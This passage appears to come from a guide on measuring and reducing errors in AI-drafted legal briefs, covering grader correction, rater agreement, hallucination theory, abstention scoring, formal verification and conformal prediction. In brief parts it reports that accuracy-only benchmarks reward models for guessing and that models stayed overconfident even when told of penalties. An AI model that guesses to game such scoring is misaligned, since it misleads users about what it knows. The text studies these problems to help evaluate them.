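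As with repeated drafts, a verdict can be wrong even when two wordings both produce it. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it always listed the correct candidate first, so a model that always answered "A" looked perfect.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The office can correct the overall rate if it knows how often the grader errs in each direction. *Sensitivity* is the share of defective drafts that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound drafts that it passes. The flagged drafts include both real defects and false alarms:

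flagged rate = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also use it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), but they define a "positive" as a correct answer rather than a defect, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped.

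Suppose the grader flags 6% of the drafts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. In a year, the grader flags 600 drafts. About 312 of them are defective and 288 are false alarms, and the grader passes another 78 defective drafts. The correction gives how many drafts are defective but doesn't show which of the 600 flags are right.

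Small changes in specificity greatly affect the corrected rate, which falls to 1.3% if specificity is 95% instead of 97%. At 94%, false alarms would account for all the flags, and the corrected rate would be zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60%, for example, a one-point change in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points.

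To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the office needs a *calibration set* of drafts that both people and the grader have judged. Suppose it has 200 sound drafts, of which the grader passes 194, and 50 defective ones, of which it flags 40. Lee and colleagues recommend a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the calibration set and the graded drafts. Here, that interval for the defect rate runs from almost zero to about 6.7%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so the office should put any further effort into labelling additional sound drafts.

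A human audit that finds 10 defective drafts in a random sample of 250 gives a narrower interval of 2.2% to 7.2%. For an office with few defects, grading 10,000 drafts by machine can therefore give a less precise estimate of the overall rate than reading 250 carefully. The calibration set is also hard to collect. At a defect rate of 5%, people would have to read about 1,000 random drafts to find 50 defective ones. The office could instead take defective drafts from reviewers' past corrections, but these would contain the defects that people notice easily, so the grader's sensitivity might look better than it is.

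Human auditors miss defects too. If they find 80% of defective drafts and raise no false alarms, an observed defect rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%, and the upper bound on the defect rate after 300 clean audits rises from 0.99% to 1.24%.

### Measuring judgements when experts disagree

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a draft is defective. Severity grades may depend on who assigns them, so at least two people should grade the same drafts separately, and the office should report how well they agree.

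Raw agreement can be misleading because auditors sometimes agree by chance. If two auditors each call 90% of the grades sound, choosing at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the drafts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the auditors agree on 88% of drafts, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

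Kappa suits two fixed raters who both judge every draft. Caban recommends *Krippendorff's alpha* when the severity scale is ordered or the group of raters changes. Alpha can treat "minor" against "serious" as a bigger disagreement than "moderate" against "serious". On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban selected, 26 reported no statistic of this kind.

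Experts can fall far short of that standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They had detailed five-point scales and a 90-minute training session, and didn't know which model had written each response. Across all eight criteria, alpha was 0.147. By another measure, only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD.

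On one criterion, whether the response made the AI's limits clear, alpha was −0.203, meaning agreement was worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Interviews showed that the raters disagreed because this psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas a colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that none of the experts holds. The study had three raters in one field, so it can't show how common such disagreement is elsewhere, but it shows that expertise and training don't ensure agreement.

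An office in this position can adopt one of the two rules as its substitute specification. The auditors will then agree more often, but their agreement won't show that the rule is right.

When no rule works, the office can use a panel's verdict instead of one expert's. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, eight to ten experts rated each transcript. The reliability of a single expert's scores was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales and 0.03 on the fifth. For averaged scores, the figures were 0.79 to 0.84 on those four scales and 0.30 on the fifth. But the group of experts varied, so the paper reports these figures as descriptive summaries, not as estimates of how reliable each transcript's average score was.

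A second panel may still reach different verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2014 and 2021. Each year, two committees independently reviewed the same tenth, roughly, of the submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The office should therefore say which panel it used and how its members voted. Suppose three people read 100 drafts. All three reject the severity grade in 3 of them, and one or two reject it in another 6. The defect rate is 3% if a defect needs a unanimous vote and 9% if a single objection is enough. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting a single figure in between.

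An office can also use the panel's verdicts to test an AI grader. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models graded AI responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. An office that looked only at the average could miss that its grader is unreliable on the criterion that matters most.

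Later events sometimes show whether a judgement was sound. If briefs gave a group of claims a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them should succeed. This evidence may take years to arrive, and the office's decisions limit it. If the office settles a claim, nobody learns what a court would have awarded. A sensible recommendation can also turn out badly by chance, so the office has to look at groups of cases rather than single ones.

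### When the inputs change

A defect rate measured on last year's drafts applies to next year's only if the cases are similar. Suppose 9,000 of the office's cases are routine, with a defect rate of 3%, and 1,000 are complex, with a rate of 23%. The office gets 270 + 230 = 500 defective drafts. If it takes on 7,000 routine cases and 3,000 complex ones the next year, it should expect 210 + 690 = 900 defective drafts. The overall rate rises from 5% to 9%, although the model is no worse at either kind of case.

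The office can recalculate the total for a new mix of cases if the auditors record the type of each case and audit enough of each type. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 complex cases, so the office may want to sample those more heavily and weight the results afterwards.

Invented test cases are a poor substitute for real ones. Caban describes a study in which language models played the customers of a retail service agent. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests with real people, the simulations made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

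A correction for an AI grader can go out of date in the same way. The formula still works if the share of defective drafts changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But a new drafting model might make subtler mistakes, which the grader would miss more often, and the corrected rate would then be too low. The office would need people to label drafts from the new model to check whether the grader's accuracy had changed.

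The office has no old rate to adjust when a type of case is new. If auditors read 30 drafts on the first claims under a new law and find no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate for that type is 9.5%, no matter how many clean drafts the office has on older claims.

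## Whether errors can be brought to zero

Even if an audit finds no errors, some may remain, however many drafts the office checks. Several researchers have therefore asked whether a language model could ever be completely free of errors, which an audit cannot determine. Some have published proofs that it could not, and others have replied to them. Whether each result applies to the office depends on what its proof assumes about models, questions and errors.

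### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broadest claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a *computable function*, a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes with an output. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output, given by a ground-truth function, f. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on even one input.

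Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training. The list may be infinite, provided that a computer could generate it.
2. List every possible input, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Enter each model's output for each input in a table.
4. Go down the diagonal of the table and define f so that it differs from h₀ on s₀, from h₁ on s₁, and so on.

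For yes-or-no questions, the table might begin like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | yes |
| h₁ | no | **no** | yes |
| h₂ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| f | no | yes | no |

No model on the list matches f, because each one differs from it in at least one column. More training can't help, since every later stage of training already has its own row. The models fail even though a computer could work out f by following the same steps. If the number of possible answers is unlimited, as it is for free text, a similar construction makes f differ at each input from every model listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

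The argument's weak point is that f is built to contradict the model. A pocket calculator that adds perfectly is also a computable function, so some f contradicts it, such as one on which 2 + 2 is 5. That doesn't mean the calculator can't add. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. But the proof gives no reason to think that the correct contents of a brief follow a function built to contradict the model that drafts it.

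*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* draws the stronger conclusion that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible". It adds that a second model can't remove all of the first one's errors, because the diagonal argument applies to the second model too.

The paper also gives an example that doesn't depend on an invented f. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a model answered this correctly for all but finitely many programs. Someone could store the correct answers for those exceptions in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the problem for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The argument works only if the model has to answer yes or no every time, because a model that can reply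 "I can't determine this" need not make any false statement.

Another argument in the paper concerns model size. A model stored in c bits can have at most 2ᶜ forms, while n unrelated yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers. If n is larger than c, some combinations match no model of that size. This limits what a model can store in its parameters, but the office supplies the facts of each case in the file.

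### Infinitely many failures can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They object that it counts the inputs on which a model fails but doesn't account for how often those inputs would occur in use.

An infinite set can have a very small probability. Suppose a machine picks 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are 20 or higher, but the chance of picking one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The office's defect rate is also a probability, because it depends on which cases arrive. If all the failing inputs together had a probability of one in a million, the office could expect one defective draft per century.

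Suzuki and colleagues also prove that at least one training method can reduce the probability of hallucination below any chosen level above zero. It works for any ground truth with at least one acceptable answer to each question, and for any distribution of questions. The deliberately crude method stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough examples, the store contains nearly every question likely to come up.

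The assumptions are demanding. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions in use, and every training answer must be acceptable. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters, and a case file is far longer. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case unless it uses some regularity in language.

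Nobody could build a drafting system this way, and the paper does not propose doing so. It aims to show that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors people see in practice, and it succeeds, because the argument is compatible with a defect rate of 5% or one in a billion. If a system errs often, the cause must be its data or its algorithms.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues' proof that pretraining leads to errors, even with error-free training text, gives more detail about how often errors occur. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the new title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper connects the errors a model generates to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

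They imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text "valid" if it gives the text a probability above a fixed threshold, 1/|E|, and "error" if it does not. The bound is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error;
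- err_iiv is the share of texts that it labels wrongly in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid");
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible texts that are valid and erroneous;
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to those same texts.

The proof covers the two ways of mislabelling a text. If the model labels an error "valid", it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

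If the model labels a valid text "error", that text lies below the threshold. When δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. The valid texts there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total must belong to errors, so the model will sometimes generate them.

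A version for questions and answers has the same form. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the model mislabels 10% of the texts in the test and δ is 1%, it must generate errors at least 20 − 0.5 − 1 = 18.5% of the time.

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because training will usually raise or lower all the probabilities above the threshold if doing so would fit the training text better. In this limited sense, a pretrained model is calibrated. A model that never errs on facts it could not have learned must have a large δ.

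### Birthdays that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training data. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on the error rate that depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about birthdays at least 20% of the time.

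The reasoning builds on an estimate Turing devised. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species recorded only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the log. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about a fifth of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A calibrated model gives dates for these people roughly as often as the training text would, but its guesses are right only about once in 365 times.

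The full bound has correction terms. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, this comes to 18% minus δ. For one million examples, it is 7.7% minus δ, so the rounded figure of 20% holds only for very large training sets. The bound is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that would have an error rate of at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples. They say later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

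This doesn't contradict Suzuki and colleagues, who assume that the training data can grow without limit. As it grows, facts that people ask about with any regularity appear repeatedly, and the singleton rate falls.

A low singleton rate doesn't ensure accuracy, however. Nearly all country capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages and in other works' references, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model represents the information poorly.

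An extreme example of a poor model is one that predicts each word from only the previous two. Its input is "out of" after both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If both beginnings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Only a model that used more of the sentence would do better, however much data the first was trained on. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a modern example: DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which works through the word letter by letter before answering, counts reliably.

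### Abstaining instead of guessing

These bounds apply to pretrained models and don't cover post-training, which can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have had only pretraining. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, but it can't write a brief.

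In OpenAI's summary of their research, Kalai and colleagues explain that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, but that the models' accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A system can therefore make no false statements and still fail to answer many questions.

Most deployed models seem to guess more than they need to. Kalai and colleagues blame scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, with more than three-quarters of its answers wrong.

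A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Exams have long used such penalties, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk.

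They also tested how scoring affects a simple remedy for hallucination. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then compared its two answers, gave the first if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
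| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed many wrong answers from every model, but it also removed some correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models, while one who subtracted a point for each wrong answer would adopt it for all four. Scoring by accuracy alone therefore discourages a useful remedy, but this result doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from such scoring. Like voting, the check can't catch a mistake that the model repeats.

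Telling a model about the penalty was not enough to make it cautious. When the question stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points and the researchers left out the check, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. An office that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" in its instructions should therefore test whether the model follows that instruction.

The office can set its own threshold by comparing the staff time that blank and wrong grades take. Suppose staff need 15 minutes to fill in a severity grade the model left blank, while a wrong grade adds ten hours of work later. Leaving the grade blank saves time on average unless the model is more than 1 − 0.25/10, or 97.5%, likely to be right.

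A blank grade isn't a false statement, but the owner of the brief would still send the draft back, so it counts as a defect by the office's definition. The advantage is that anyone who opens the draft can see exactly what is missing, whereas a wrong grade looks just like a right one.

### Never erring and covering every valid answer

A system could also avoid errors by keeping to a small range of safe outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a mathematical model of this problem in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang extend the model in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026).

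The model is a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a *language*, which here means any infinite set of valid strings, from a collection that the generator knows. At each step the adversary reveals another valid string, and the generator has to produce one that the adversary hasn't revealed. The generator succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can succeed for every *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because identifying the adversary's language in the same game is often impossible.

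Avoiding all errors can mean leaving out valid strings. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones, and the valid set is either all whole numbers or all those from some unknown minimum upwards. The smallest example so far is −5. A generator that never goes below the smallest example it has seen makes no errors, but if there is no minimum, it always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. A generator that tries −6 makes an error if the minimum is −5. No finite number of examples can establish whether there is a minimum.

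Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied the trade-off between validity and breadth in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025). Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones (*mode collapse*).

Panigrahi and colleagues report that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the target language for every countable collection of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

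Panigrahi and colleagues allow the generator to make infinitely many errors and ask how frequent they must be. A generator that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 21 in the first 1,048,576 steps, and its error rate falls towards zero. The researchers prove that for some collections, no generator can guarantee finitely many errors, but one can guarantee an error rate that falls to zero. For any rate above zero, some collection requires at least that rate. For one collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

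Tolerating more errors doesn't always improve coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which a generator can eventually stop making errors, but the share of the language it covers is zero, and allowing more errors never raises the share that can be guaranteed.

They also point out that a generator can lower its error rate by repeating correct strings. Similarly, if someone in the office measured errors per sentence, standard paragraphs that are correct in every brief could make the rate look low, even if many sentences about the particular case were wrong.

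These results describe what happens "in the limit", after an unlimited number of steps. A generator with finitely many errors might still make a million of them, and it cannot detect which one is the last. The collections that force a positive error rate are also uncountable, so they are far larger than any list of document types an office could write. The trade-off between errors and coverage still matters when a vendor reports very few errors, because the system may be accurate or it may produce the same safe recommendation for almost every case.

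### The claim that hallucination control is impossible

The title of *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) suggests a stronger result than any of these. The paper treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to shape the answer. It considers four requirements: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the answer is no more confident than that knowledge justifies, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can meet all four requirements when the parts compete over a fact they all hold.

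A later revision states the theorem's limits. The theorem does not prove that every model must fail or that every question must lead to failure, and the "excess confidence" it identifies can accompany a correct answer. The result also depends on how one divides the model into parts and accounts for their contributions.

One of the paper's own examples shows that a failure in this sense can be far from a defect. A user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. The reply "they were negotiating a trade agreement, but I don't know the outcome" falls short because a user may find it unsatisfying, although it would be exactly right in a brief.

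The distinction between truth and support is more useful to an office. Karpowicz argues that nothing inside a model can certify in every case that an answer is true, but an outside check can sometimes establish that the answer is supported by a given body of evidence. The answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong, and that evidence may not support every correct answer.

### Narrow fields and open drafting

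A system can fill in some parts of the office's briefs without ever making a false statement. For example, a program can copy the case number from the file if it appears in the court register, and otherwise leave the field blank. The diagonal argument doesn't apply here, because the office has fixed the correct answer in advance instead of letting an adversary choose it. Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't apply either, because the program isn't imitating a distribution of text. If 200 of the 10,000 files have no usable number, staff will have 200 blanks to fill in.

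The recommendation, however, has to respond to facts that nobody foresaw, so a fixed list of safe answers would leave out many good ones. A system that abstained in every difficult case would make fewer errors but leave staff to write the recommendations they most need help with. The work on pretraining and on coverage gives reasons to expect some errors when a system must say something useful about almost any case, but it doesn't establish a minimum error rate for the office's system.

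To calculate such a minimum from Kalai and colleagues' bound, the office would need the value of δ for its own model and how often each relevant fact appears in the training data, which vendors generally don't publish. The result would describe a base model that answers from memory, whereas the office uses a post-trained model that is given the case file. It would also be only a lower bound, so the true error rate could be much higher.

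A vendor may therefore be right that no one can promise an error-free recommendation for every possible case. But this doesn't explain why its system produces defects in 5% of drafts rather than 0.05%, a difference of 495 defective briefs a year.

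## Obtaining the guarantees that exist

Nobody can guarantee that everything in an open-ended brief is correct, but the office can obtain guarantees about parts of one. A formal proof can establish that a property holds for every input. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often an output is wrong. Constrained output prevents certain errors by having ordinary software do some of the model's work.

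### Letting a small program check the proof

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets people verify a long proof without trusting its author or reading every line. The author writes the statement and the proof in formal notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and it applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

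Dafny does something similar for software. A programmer writes conditions next to the program, such as "the result equals the sum of the listed amounts", and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the conditions hold for every permitted input. With a language model as the author, the procedure is:

1. A person writes or approves the formal statement.
2. The model writes a proof, or a program with whatever the checker needs to verify it.
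3. The checker accepts the work or reports where it fails.
4. After a failure, the model tries again.
5. Someone confirms that the accepted version has no gaps. In Lean, for example, the keyword "sorry" lets an author skip a step, and an author can also add new axioms.

If the model fails 19 times out of 20, the office waits longer for a result, but the checker rejects the 19 bad attempts. An accepted proof is guaranteed to show that the formal statement follows from the axioms. An accepted program is guaranteed to turn every input that meets the stated input conditions into an output that meets the stated output conditions. The office has to trust the checker and the statement, but not the model.

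OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without this protection. In August 2026 it released ten results, all of which had Lean proofs with no skipped steps, according to Quartz (2026). Its 6 October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, reported Lean versions of only "many of the proofs". In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%.

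OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, including one with a wrong sign. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that nobody has checked in Lean.

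### When the formal statement is not what anyone meant

Suppose the office asks the model for a program that calculates the amount owed, and gives the specification as "the amount owed equals the sum of the entries in the payments column". The model writes the program, and Dafny verifies that it meets this specification for every possible case file. The proof is valid, but the column also contains returned deposits, which the specification should have excluded, so the amount is still wrong in the same 300 cases a year.

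Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to see. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, discuss the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", which their own students had to write in Alloy, a specification language. In their example, a person can be a student, a professor, both or neither. One wrong version requires every student to be enrolled in some course. That version also allows a professor who isn't a student to enrol, so a single test case with such an enrolment exposes the mistake.

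The most common wrong version was "no professor is enrolled in a course". It passes that test and a second one in which the only person enrolled is a student. But it prevents a professor who is also a student from enrolling, and it allows someone who is neither to enroll.

The students' course exercise had 15 requirements, most of them one short sentence. Over the years, students submitted between 33 and 312 wrong versions of each, 137 on average, counting logically equivalent versions as one. Professionals would presumably do better. But the requirement with 312 wrong versions, "A professor cannot teach colleagues", was hard partly because of an ordinary word. Many students took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but it was meant to cover only professors who teach a course together. An office that writes a rule about "related claims" could easily have the same problem.

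One remedy is to test the specification on examples before proving anything. Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 generate cases that a requirement should allow and cases that it should forbid. These cases detected many of the wrong versions. The office could do the same and have a staff member confirm each case. Tests can still miss subtle errors, as the two tests above did.

Another remedy is to show people what a specification permits. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) does this for policies that determine who may use which files and services in a cloud system. Administrators often cannot tell whether such a policy permits exactly what they intend. The paper presents a tool that works out which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy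 changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. The paper also reports that language models could explain policies fluently but could not reliably reason about their exact meaning, so a model's explanation would be a poor substitute for the tool.

Even if the formal statement is right, the prose next to it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a version of GPT-6 Astra a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

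Bastounis and colleagues found a related mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result uses five, so it is weaker and doesn't establish the lemma as written. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

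The office would face this problem if verified code calculated the amount owed and the model then wrote a paragraph explaining it. The explanation could be wrong even if the amount was right, and a reader who saw "verified" at the top of the page might trust both.

### Checking answers against written rules

Much of what an office writes has to follow a policy or a statute. Amazon's *Automated Reasoning checks* apply formal logic to such text. *VERAFI* (2025) explains that a language model translates the written policy into formal rules, each with a version in ordinary language. To check an answer, the software translates the answer's claims into the same formal terms, and a logic solver determines whether they agree with the rules.

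Suppose a rule bars claims filed more than three years after the accident, unless the claimant was under 18. A draft puts the accident on 4 March 2021 and the filing on 10 March 2024, describes the claimant as an adult, and concludes that the claim is in time. The solver finds a contradiction. If the draft had wrongly put the accident on 14 March, it would have passed. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but those facts may be false.

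The translation can also go wrong. A translated rule that lacked the exception for minors would reject correct drafts. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a similar system for turning policies into checking code, names two properties that the translation needs. A translation is *sound* if each checker matches its rule on all inputs, and *complete* if every rule has a checker. Because a language model does the translating, developers can aim for a high level of both properties but can't assume either. *interwhen* also separates exact rules, such as one that cancelled orders may be refunded only to the original payment source, from guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", which are much harder to check.

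When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is a best-case figure for how often the check correctly judges whether a statement agrees with the policy. It doesn't measure the share of answers that are correct.

Suppose that 100 of the office's 500 defective drafts break an encoded rule, and that the check is right about 99% of the drafts that break a rule and 99% of those that don't. It flags 99 of the 100 drafts that break a rule and 99 of the other 9,900, so half of the drafts it flags break no rule. Even if staff correct every flagged draft that breaks a rule, about 400 defective drafts remain, nearly all with defects that no encoded rule covers.

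### Turning past errors into a promise

Some things in a brief are uncertain by nature, such as the final cost of a claim. *Conformal prediction* provides a range for a quantity like this, with a stated probability that the range is wide enough. It works with any model, although a poor model produces wide ranges. To obtain 90% coverage, the office would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 499 past cases whose final cost is known and that nobody used to build or adjust the system.
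2. Have the system estimate the cost of each one.
3. Give each case a score, which here is the difference between the estimate and the final cost.
4. Sort the scores and take the 450th smallest as the threshold.
5. For each new case, report the estimate plus or minus the threshold.

If the 450th smallest error is £1,800 and the system estimates a new claim at £12,000, the brief gives a range of £10,200 to £13,800.

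The reason this works is simple. Add the new case to the 499 old ones and rank all 500 errors by size. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 500. The range contains the final cost whenever that rank is 450 or lower, and the probability of this is 450/500, or 90%. (If some errors are equal, it may be slightly higher.) For n calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α, the office takes the score with rank

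k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 499 cases that the office might have collected. By chance, its actual set may be easier or harder than most. With 499 cases, the true coverage of the resulting threshold will usually be between about 87% and 93%.

### Removing doubtful claims from a text

A paragraph has no single number to put a range around. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solved this by making the text less specific until it is probably right. Their method splits a text into separate claims and removes the least reliable ones. In the office, it could work like this:

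1. Software splits each of 499 old drafts into claims and gives every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. People mark each claim as true or false.
3. Each draft's score is the highest confidence that the software gave to a false claim, or zero if the draft has no false claims.
4. The office sorts the 499 scores and picks a threshold, as before.
5. In each new draft, software deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold and joins up the rest.

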